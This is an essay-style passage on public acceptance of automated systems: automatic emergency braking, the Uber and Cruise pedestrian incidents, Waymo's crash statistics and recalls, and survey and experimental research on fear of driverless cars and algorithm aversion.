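A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that is travelling at about 45 mph and detects a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead stops after 31 metres. A driver who notices the vehicle at the same moment, but takes 1.5 seconds to get the brakes working, covers 30 metres before the car starts to slow and hits the vehicle at about 35 mph. On a wet road, where the car might slow by only 5 metres per second every second, AEB would not prevent the collision, but it would cut the speed of impact to about 17 mph.

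Designers have to choose how long the system waits before braking. In the dry-road example, it could wait until the obstacle was 31 metres away. Waiting gives the driver a chance to steer round the obstacle and the software time to recognise a false alarm, such as a metal sign or a car parked on a bend. Braking sooner would prevent more collisions but also stop more cars unnecessarily, possibly with a lorry close behind. Defibrillator designers face a similar choice between missing needed shocks and giving unnecessary ones.

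### Crashes prevented and false alarms

The best-known estimate of how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes, the institute's Jessica Cicchino found that cars with AEB and a collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles 50% less often than the same models without them. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the American government, later found a reduction of 49%, and 52% for recent models. Drivers who chose AEB when it was an optional extra may have been more careful than average, which could inflate such figures, but the estimates have not shrunk since AEB became standard equipment.

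Pedestrians benefit less from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cicchino's 2022 study found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars whose AEB could detect people, but no difference on unlit roads at night. PARTS put the overall reduction in pedestrian crashes at only 9%.

AEB also brakes when nothing is there. In February 2022 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars. Many drivers who experience unexpected braking never report it to a regulator, so the true rate of such incidents must be higher.

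### Who argued about the braking rules

The European Union has required AEB on new car models since July 2022 and on every new car since July 2024. Since July 2026 every new car has also had to be able to brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Newspapers that covered the 2019 law behind these rules concentrated on another of its safety measures, a device that helps drivers keep to the speed limit.

In 2016, American carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) voluntarily. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set a binding standard in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that new cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to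 comply.

At 62 mph, on the assumptions used above, a car needs about 56 metres to stop. It therefore has to start braking almost twice as far away as at 45 mph, when its sensors provide less information about what is ahead. This partly supports the carmakers' complaint that the standard will cause needless braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rules on warning lights and sounds, corrected an error in one test and rejected the other requests. The group's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

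The alliance sued in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Trump administration reviews the standard. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. The 2029 deadline stands unless the department adopts the change.

Most of the organised argument came from businesses. SEMA, which represents companies that make parts for modifying cars, sent extensive comments and secured a section on such modifications in the final rule, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. The disputes were over speeds, costs, deadlines and false alarms, and hardly at all over whether a car should brake without its driver's consent. The wider public seems to have paid little attention, although people do know automatic emergency braking as a feature. In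 a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 64% of American drivers wanted it in their next car, eDriving reported.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg one night in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, calls this the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent "erratic vehicle behavior", and had not designed the system to alert the person in the driver's seat.

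The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted AEB, which Uber had also switched off during computer control. The 2019 final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described simulations by Volvo in which this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes would have worked. But by the stopping figures used above, even braking from 40 mph 1.3 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to about 13 mph by the time it reached her, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

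To avoid false alarms, Uber relied on its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Police concluded that Vasquez had probably been watching a television programme on a phone. Studies of cockpit automation had found long before that people tend to lose attention when they monitor a machine that rarely needs intervention. The NTSB put Vasquez's distraction first among the causes, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits this outcome better than the 737 MAX case, although Vasquez, unlike the MAX pilots, knew what the job was.

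### Forty million choices between victims

Seven months after Herzberg's death, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) in *Nature*. Their website asked visitors to choose the more acceptable of two outcomes for a driverless car with failed brakes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or one child in the car. The researchers varied the characters at random to estimate how much each trait affected the choice. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

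People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. Participants were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so the results are more reliable for comparing scenarios than for estimating what any country's population wants. Some preferences would also be hard to put into practice. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars should not choose victims by age.

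The survey made the moral dilemmas of driverless cars a topic of everyday conversation, but the Uber car failed to work out what was in front of it and never chose between victims. Three of the researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, have argued that the dilemmas matter anyway, because ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that gives a cyclist more room, for example, moves closer to the traffic on its other side. This is a fair point, and it also applies to AEB. Its designers have decided how much danger to people in the car behind is acceptable to protect a pedestrian in front, but no survey of similar scale has asked the public about that trade-off.

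### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

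Cruise told journalists and officials about the first part of the event but left out the dragging. Lawyers whom the company hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it and nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted it too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

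A human driver caused the initial collision, and a clumsy manoeuvre by the Cruise car made it worse. Cruise might have kept its permits despite this, but it lost them partly because officials could no longer rely on what it told them. Officials need that trust when a company holds nearly all the evidence. Guidant had also failed to disclose a fault in its defibrillators, and patients had died before outsiders learned of it. Cruise's omission came to light within weeks, partly because companies must report such crashes.

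### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. It also publishes comparisons of its cars with human drivers. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

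Driverless car companies had to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers report fewer than half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of 736 genuine crashes involving several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024 met that standard. They then compared 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas.

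| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo: with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: with an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

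Both sources find that Waymo's cars have about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but one estimate of the human crash rate is two and a half times the other. Waymo raises its human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. The same adjustment would raise the lower estimate from 1.49 to about 2.2. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis work. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places Waymo did not serve. They found Waymo only 35% better than human drivers there, compared with 76% better in Phoenix and 3% worse in Austin, where it had driven little.

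The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many older cars without AEB. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that accounted for the older cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars with driver assistance. Waymo published the study, but the claims data make it harder for the company to bias the results in its favour.

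About half the Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, so there were fewer people in them to injure. This is a real benefit if the empty car replaces one with a driver in it, but not if it is extra traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that Waymo drove nearly half of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a passenger.

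Deaths are still too rare for a good comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one over their 50 million miles. They were in none, which could easily be luck. By June 2026 the expected number had risen to about six, but Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

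Raw crash counts can also mislead by making a growing fleet look more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. A headline about the tripling is accurate but gives a passenger almost no information about the risk of a ride.

### School buses and closed freeways

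Waymo's recent controversies have mostly involved dangerous conduct that did not end in a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Schools in Austin recorded 19 occasions when a Waymo did not stop properly, including one when a pupil was crossing. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

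In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Waymo may well be right about the braking, but its claim does not address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

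The most serious problems occurred on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported 11 incidents in which Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reported that California had ordered Waymo off its freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard". *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) described the company's decision to stop freeway trips everywhere. News of two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, came on 30 November. One was for cars entering closed lanes, and the other was for cars that did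 not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

None of this contradicts the crash rates, because both comparisons exclude freeways. The crash rates also can't settle the regulators' worry, because a car that drives among road workers adds nothing to the injury figures until it hits someone. Every Waymo runs much the same software, so a fault appears throughout the fleet, whereas one human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. A good repair can also reach every car at once, but the school bus cases show that Waymo may think it has fixed a fault when it has not.

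### What drivers have told AAA and Pew

AAA has asked American drivers for about a decade whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% were afraid, although 59% wanted some autonomous technology in their next vehicle. Late that year, the share who were afraid was 63%. Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that it rose to 73% after Herzberg's death and other crashes. The crashes are an obvious explanation for the rise, though some of the movement may be noise, since fear had just fallen by 15 points for no obvious reason.

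In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars was down to 55% in 2022, then jumped to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA published the 2023 result months before the Cruise collision. The next survey, after the collision, found two-thirds of drivers afraid and 9% trusting, according to Quartz. The Cruise scandal therefore had no visible effect on the survey results, despite all the coverage. In 2025 about six in ten drivers were afraid and 13% would trust the cars (Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). AAA does not seem to have published a figure for 2026.

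In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle rose from 50% in 2014 to 56% in 2017 and 63% in 2021, whereas AAA's measure of reluctance rose and fell. Pew switched from telephone to online interviews after its 2014 survey, which may account for part of the rise. Its later questions have been about AI more generally. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), a research brief from AAA's foundation, found growing comfort with fully automated trains but declining comfort with robotaxis and private cars.

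Most of these people were judging self-driving cars without having tried one. In early 2026 Batur and Pendyala found that about one American adult in fourteen had ridden in a self-driving car. Riding in a driverless taxi is better evidence of acceptance than boarding an airliner, because airline passengers cannot choose a human landing, while a Waymo passenger knows that no one is driving and could usually have called a taxi with a driver. Californians took 1.5 million driverless rides in September 2026. Pedestrians and other drivers could not choose whether to share the road with those taxis.

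### Does using a machine make people trust it?

In 2019 AAA found that 74% of drivers whose cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB) trusted it, compared with 38% of drivers whose cars did not, according to Axios' *Self-driving cars and the fear of the unknown* (2019). AAA concluded that experience makes people comfortable with the technology and might eventually win them over to self-driving cars. The survey cannot show that experience has this effect, because people who already trusted AEB were more likely to pay for it.

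In the same survey, the gap in trust between owners and others was about as large for AEB (36 points) as for adaptive cruise control (33 points, 72% against 39%), which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Drivers use adaptive cruise control for hours at a time, while AEB may not brake once in years, so if use created the trust, the gap should be larger for adaptive cruise control. This is a rough test, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from who buys the cars, or from having a feature that has caused no trouble.

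A better test is now possible because automatic emergency braking (AEB) is standard. Researchers could ask people how much they trust AEB shortly before they replace an old car, and again a year later. Few would have chosen the new car for its AEB, so a rise in trust would be hard to attribute to their earlier opinions. Even then, trust in AEB might not carry over to driverless cars. As AEB spread through the American fleet between 2019 and 2025, fear of self-driving cars fell only from 71% to about 60%, with large swings in between.

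Bad human driving might also make people more accepting of driverless cars. Rafe and Das (2026) tested this in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, using Pew's answers from 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Pew asked how serious six problems, including speeding and phone use at the wheel, were in people's communities, and whether AI would drive someone from place to place better or worse than a person. Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, those more worried about local driving rated AI driving slightly higher, by 0.037 on a four-step scale for each unit of worry. But worried people were also more negative about AI in general, which lowered their rating by 0.025. The net effect, 0.012, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

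Despite the title, the six questions measured how bad people thought local driving was, not whether it had got worse. People who worried more about local driving tended to think better of AI driving, but they had an even stronger tendency to think better of AI at writing news stories, which is hard to explain by frustration with other drivers. The study therefore gives little reason to think that worse driving will make people want driverless cars.

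### How much safer than a human

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants in total, on how safe a driverless car would have to be before people would give up driving themselves. Participants wanted extremely high standards, which the researchers thought might be unrealistic. They attributed this mainly to algorithm aversion, a preference for a human even where a machine does as well or better, and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Somebody who believes they have half as many crashes as the average driver would not expect to be any safer in a car that crashes half as often as the average driver.

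In a 2019 study of Chinese participants, Peng Liu and colleagues found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be acceptable. Waymo already exceeds that level for injury crashes. It is 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark by its own figures, and 5.3 times as safe by those of Teoh and colleagues. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, it is about 3.2 times as safe. Yet most Americans remain afraid of self-driving cars. They may not know these figures or may not trust a company's account of its own safety. Shariff and colleagues suspected that safety statistics would not persuade many people, and suggested that advocates had emphasized them too much.

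GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the association of state road safety officials, objected that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a strong complaint about public policy, since tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of individuals. A sober, attentive driver in a new car with AEB is safer than average, and would be right to expect a driverless car to do more than beat the average driver before switching to one.

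## Why some machine decisions are debated and others are not

Most Americans are afraid of driverless cars, although Waymo's have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet hardly anyone objects to automated defibrillators, which decide whether to shock a person's heart. The table compares seven automated systems on features that might explain such differences in public reaction.

| System | Who could see it at work | Human beside it | Whose interests | How it arrived | What first set off public argument |
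|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoland in airliners | The crew, and passengers only if someone told them | Pilots | Everyone aboard wanted a safe landing | In stages, from 1965 | Delays in introducing it |
| Emergency autoland | Anyone aboard or listening on the radio | None needed | Everyone aboard wanted a safe landing | One aircraft type at a time, from 2020 | Its first real emergency, though most questions were about the pilots |
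| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Pilots felt its effects without knowing it existed | Two pilots | Everyone aboard wanted a safe flight | All at once, in 2017 | Two crashes |
| Public defibrillators | The bystander using one | A bystander, usually with a button to press | The patient's | Emergency crews first, then the public | A shortage of machines |
| Liver transplant score | Transplant staff | A surgeon who could refuse an offer but not redirect it | It chose between patients | All at once, in 2018 | Young patients' long waits |
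| Automatic braking | The driver, on the rare occasions when it acted | The driver | Mostly shared, with some risk to people behind | As an option, then as standard equipment | An American standard that carmakers opposed |
| Driverless cars | Everyone on the street | Nobody, except in test cars | Riders' and other road users' could conflict | City by city, after years of testing | The idea itself, before most people could ride in one |

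The table has seven cases and at least seven plausible explanations for its last column, so it can't establish which combination of explanations is right. One clear exception is still enough to show that an explanation is incomplete.

### Seven explanations

Some automated systems must go undebated because the public has never heard of them. Airlines flew the 737 MAX for 17 months before the first crash without any public debate about MCAS, and the liver score had been ranking patients for five years when journalists began covering it. But lack of awareness does not explain why the public has debated automatic braking so little. Nearly two-thirds of American drivers told AAA that they wanted it in their next car, so they had heard of it, yet they left the argument to carmakers and regulators.

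A visible human in charge might reassure people. Passengers know there are pilots in the cockpit, even if they don't know which tasks the pilots leave to automation. But the 737 MAX also had two pilots, and after the crashes people argued about how little Boeing had told pilots. Garmin designed emergency autoland to work without a pilot, yet it has caused little controversy, perhaps partly because few people fly in the aircraft that carry it.

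Shared interests explain more. Everyone aboard an airliner wants it to land safely, whereas patients waiting for a liver compete with one another. This is probably why critics of the liver score objected to the rule itself, while critics of most other systems objected to faults or secrecy. The MAX is again an exception, because nobody aboard stood to gain from MCAS pushing the nose down. Boeing's interest in avoiding training costs did conflict with the passengers' interest in safety, but counting makers' interests would not explain the difference, because nearly every system in the table would then involve a conflict, including those that drew little debate.

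Engineers introduced automatic landing in stages, which gave crews time to gain confidence in it. Driverless cars also arrived slowly, but the years of testing gave people more time to argue about them. The liver score came into use on a single day and attracted little attention for years. Gradual introduction is a good way to find faults, but there is little sign that it prevents public debate.

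Trust in regulators is harder to test as an explanation, because surveys have rarely measured it. Defibrillators seem to fit it poorly. When the FDA proposed stricter approval for them because of their faults, many commenters objected. If their confidence in the devices had depended on trust in the FDA, the agency's concerns should have weakened it, though the commenters were few and not a sample of the public. Trust in the FAA may well have helped people to board the MAX without worrying, and after the crashes Congress investigated both the FAA and Boeing.

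A good safety record does little to prevent argument. The public constantly debates Waymo's cars, even though they have a low rate of injury crashes. Defibrillators remained popular despite a poor reliability record.

The label "AI" contributed little to the controversies over MCAS and the liver score, but it does affect which machines pollsters ask about, and it may also change the answers. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined two decades of experiments and found that people reacted worst to AI in a physical form, such as a robot, and less badly to AI assistants or "mere algorithms". A driverless car is closer to a robot than the liver score is, since the score is a formula on a hospital computer.

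In the two cases where a harm clearly set off the debate, someone could trace the harm to the machine. Investigators of the MAX crashes had flight recorders. Sarah Meredith, who was waiting for a liver, had a web calculator that showed how the score treated people like her. A family whose relative dies after a defibrillator advises no shock usually has no such evidence. But people were arguing about driverless cars before one had killed a pedestrian, so debate can start without a traceable harm. Research on how people judge risk helps explain why they sometimes object in advance.

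### Voluntary risk and dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk society accepts. He compared an activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefit, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income. He distinguished voluntary risks, such as skiing, which people judge by their own values, from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station, where a controlling body sets the terms. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

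Passengers accept the risk of an automatic landing only partly by choice, because they choose to fly but the crew choose how to land. Going by Starr's figures, they should insist that the landing method be extremely safe, since they cannot choose it. The British safety target was strict, but the parliamentary debates give no sign that public demand produced it.

Starr's cube rule can accommodate defibrillators because the benefit is a chance of surviving an otherwise fatal event, although they seem an even harder case for his theory, since an unconscious patient has no choice. The rule also makes the theory rather flexible, as one can explain almost any accepted risk by assuming a large enough benefit.

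More seriously, Starr treated the risks people live with as risks they have accepted. Passengers who have never heard of autoland cannot have weighed its benefits against its dangers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly instead. Participants rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described two groups of characteristics that tended to go together:

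- Dread covers a lack of control, the potential for many deaths at once, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.
- Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects.

Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely than the public's did.

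Slovic also argued that an accident can cause alarm by signalling that worse is to come. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can therefore cause much more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains. The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in 2018, fits this argument. More than 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads that year, and hers was probably the only death to become international news.

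When airlines introduced automatic landing in the 1960s, it had most of the features that Slovic associated with public fear. It was new, passengers could neither control it nor see it working, and a failure could kill everyone aboard. Slovic's results therefore predict strong resistance, but the surviving records contain little except the reservations of some pilots. Experiments support the prediction better, since participants in Wynns and Amir's studies felt less safe when they read that an autopilot was flying at night in fog.

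The two results are compatible because Slovic's participants, like Wynns and Amir's, were reacting to something a researcher had presented to them, whereas airlines rarely gave passengers a reason to think about automatic landing. British European Airways had also presented automatic landing as a way to prevent crashes, so people may have seen it more as protection against a familiar danger than as a danger in itself.

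### Machines and moral decisions

Risk is only part of the objection, because some people think a machine should not make certain decisions however well it performs. Bigman and Gray (2018) tested this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* with Americans and Canadians recruited online. In each experiment below, participants read about either a human or a machine making a decision and rated how permissible that was from 1 to 5. The drone experiment that combined both outcomes had about 480 participants, and the others had about 240 each.

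| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike on a terrorist | Good and bad outcomes combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |

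People preferred the human every time, even when the machine's decision turned out well. A machine that chose surgery and saved the child was rated about the same as a doctor who chose surgery when the child died. This comparison is rough because the two experiments described the doctor and the machine differently. On average, people were only slightly opposed to a computer making driving decisions, rating it just below the neutral point of 3, but they were much more opposed to one deciding on parole.

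Bigman and Gray attributed the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. People rated machines low on both, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in permissibility. In an experiment meant to change this belief, participants heard a medical computer either speak in a flat voice or describe its emotions in an expressive one. The expressive version raised the permissibility rating only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspected that people found a computer with feelings eerie, which would have cancelled any gain.

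People were more willing to involve a computer when a human made the final decision. Of 100 people asked who should decide about a child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor after hearing the computer's advice. Evidence of the computer's skill also made people more willing to let it decide, but only when they compared it directly with the doctor. When both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. That share was 72% when the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. But when separate groups each read about either the computer or the doctor, the computer with the 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with the 75% rate scored 2.94.

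People may need to see human and machine records side by side before the machine's better record persuades them. Airlines and hospitals rarely offer such a comparison. Waymo does, but people have more reason to doubt a company's figures than the success rates they read in an experiment.

The experiments tested only difficult moral decisions, so the results cannot show whether people object to machines making moral decisions in particular or to machines making any important decision. Participants were also judging what should happen to strangers, and might answer differently if their own child needed the surgery.

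Of the seven systems in the first table, the liver score is the most obviously moral, since it determines who gets a chance to live. It also uses a kind of reasoning that people seem to distrust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person's interests for a greater total benefit, and distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. The liver score follows a utilitarian rule by adding up expected days of life, although it sets the order of offers instead of giving advice.

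By contrast, people may not notice that a defibrillator's design involves a moral choice about which patients bear the risk of error. The machine appears simply to read a heart rhythm, and a bystander using it sees only a diagnosis.

### Algorithm aversion

People also dislike machine decisions when much less is at stake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their course. In the first of five studies, 361 people chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, while others saw no results. Their choice applied to all of the next ten students, and they earned a dollar for each prediction close enough to the truth.

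In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, an algorithm consistently outperformed people. Yet participants who had watched the algorithm work were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They gave the example of a driver who shrugs off their own wrong turn but stops trusting a satellite navigator that suggests one.

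This could explain why being visible reduces trust in some machines. A driverless taxi makes its mistakes in traffic, where bystanders can film them. When an automatic landing goes slightly wrong, the pilots usually take over and the passengers notice nothing. If so, telling passengers about every automatic landing might reduce their trust in the system even if its record stayed the same. However, the studies involved bets of a few dollars, and nobody has shown that people respond the same way when a machine's mistake could kill them.

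In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. This supports the idea that human control reassures people, and suggests that a little is enough. A pilot's disconnect switch and the button on a defibrillator may reassure people for the same reason, even when the person using them doesn't know enough to use them well.

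In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. People changed their estimates more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than from other people. This shows that people are not automatically hostile to algorithms. It does not contradict the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, because these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

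Two large reviews have tried to reconcile such findings. Zehnle and colleagues analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would be at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the human alternative. In Bigman and Gray's driving experiment, the difference was 1.60 standard deviations, which would put the average response to the machine at about the 5th percentile.

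The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business, weaker in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent ones. The last two findings are a reason for caution about the older experiments, including Bigman and Gray's. People may also object less now because they have grown used to AI at work and at home. But the average includes many trivial uses, so it does not show that people no longer mind a machine making decisions about their lives.

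*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the other review, proposes that people prefer AI to a human only when they believe the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable people would think the AI was in each situation and how personal the task was, and participants' preferences matched the proposal.

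The theory fits several of the cases. A bystander has good reason to think a defibrillator reads heart rhythms better than they do, and nobody needs that reading to be personalised. Patients waiting for a liver want someone to consider their particular circumstances, and some were frustrated that the liver score seemed not to. The theory also explains the discomfort with autopilots in fog, if passengers don't realise that the equipment can land in conditions where a pilot cannot. Because the theory depends on people's beliefs rather than the machine's actual ability, anyone applying it to a new machine has to measure those beliefs first.

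### Does familiarity help?

If people object to machines because the machines are unfamiliar, experience should reduce the objections. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Adopting AI* with surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support, from 1 to 4, for driverless vehicles, surgery by autonomous machines, autonomous weapons and automated defence against cyberattacks.

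The 2020 survey also measured people's experience and knowledge of AI. Compared with people who scored low on this scale, those who scored high showed 9% more support for driverless vehicles, 10% more for autonomous surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, but no clear increase for weapons. Most of the effect came from using AI, for example at work or to choose films. People who correctly answered questions about how AI works were no more supportive than others, perhaps because the questions were too hard. This suggests that familiarity makes people more comfortable with automated systems even if they don't understand them any better.

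Experience with letting someone else drive seemed to matter more. Among 564 people who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported driverless vehicles, compared with 63% of those who used one a few times a year. The difference remained large after the researchers controlled for age, education and other characteristics. Horowitz and colleagues argued that people who have already handed a task to a stranger find it easier to hand it to a machine, while people who do the task themselves resist giving it up. That resistance is the "contempt" in the paper's subtitle, *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*.

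The argument would help to explain why automatic landing caused less trouble than driverless cars. Airline passengers have never controlled the aircraft, so autoland takes no control from them, whereas a driverless car takes over something most adults do every day. However, the survey's other tests of the idea did not support it. Patients also give up control to a surgeon, so autonomous surgery should have had more support than driverless vehicles, but there was no significant difference. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of driverless vehicles than people with one (2.52 to 2.37), but that difference could have been due to chance. People who try ride-hailing apps may simply be more open to new things.

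Respondents were generally keener on developing these machines than on using them. In 2020, support for driverless vehicles averaged 2.41, while willingness to ride in one averaged 2.19. Someone who favours the technology in a public debate may still want a human to drive them.

### Driverless ambulances

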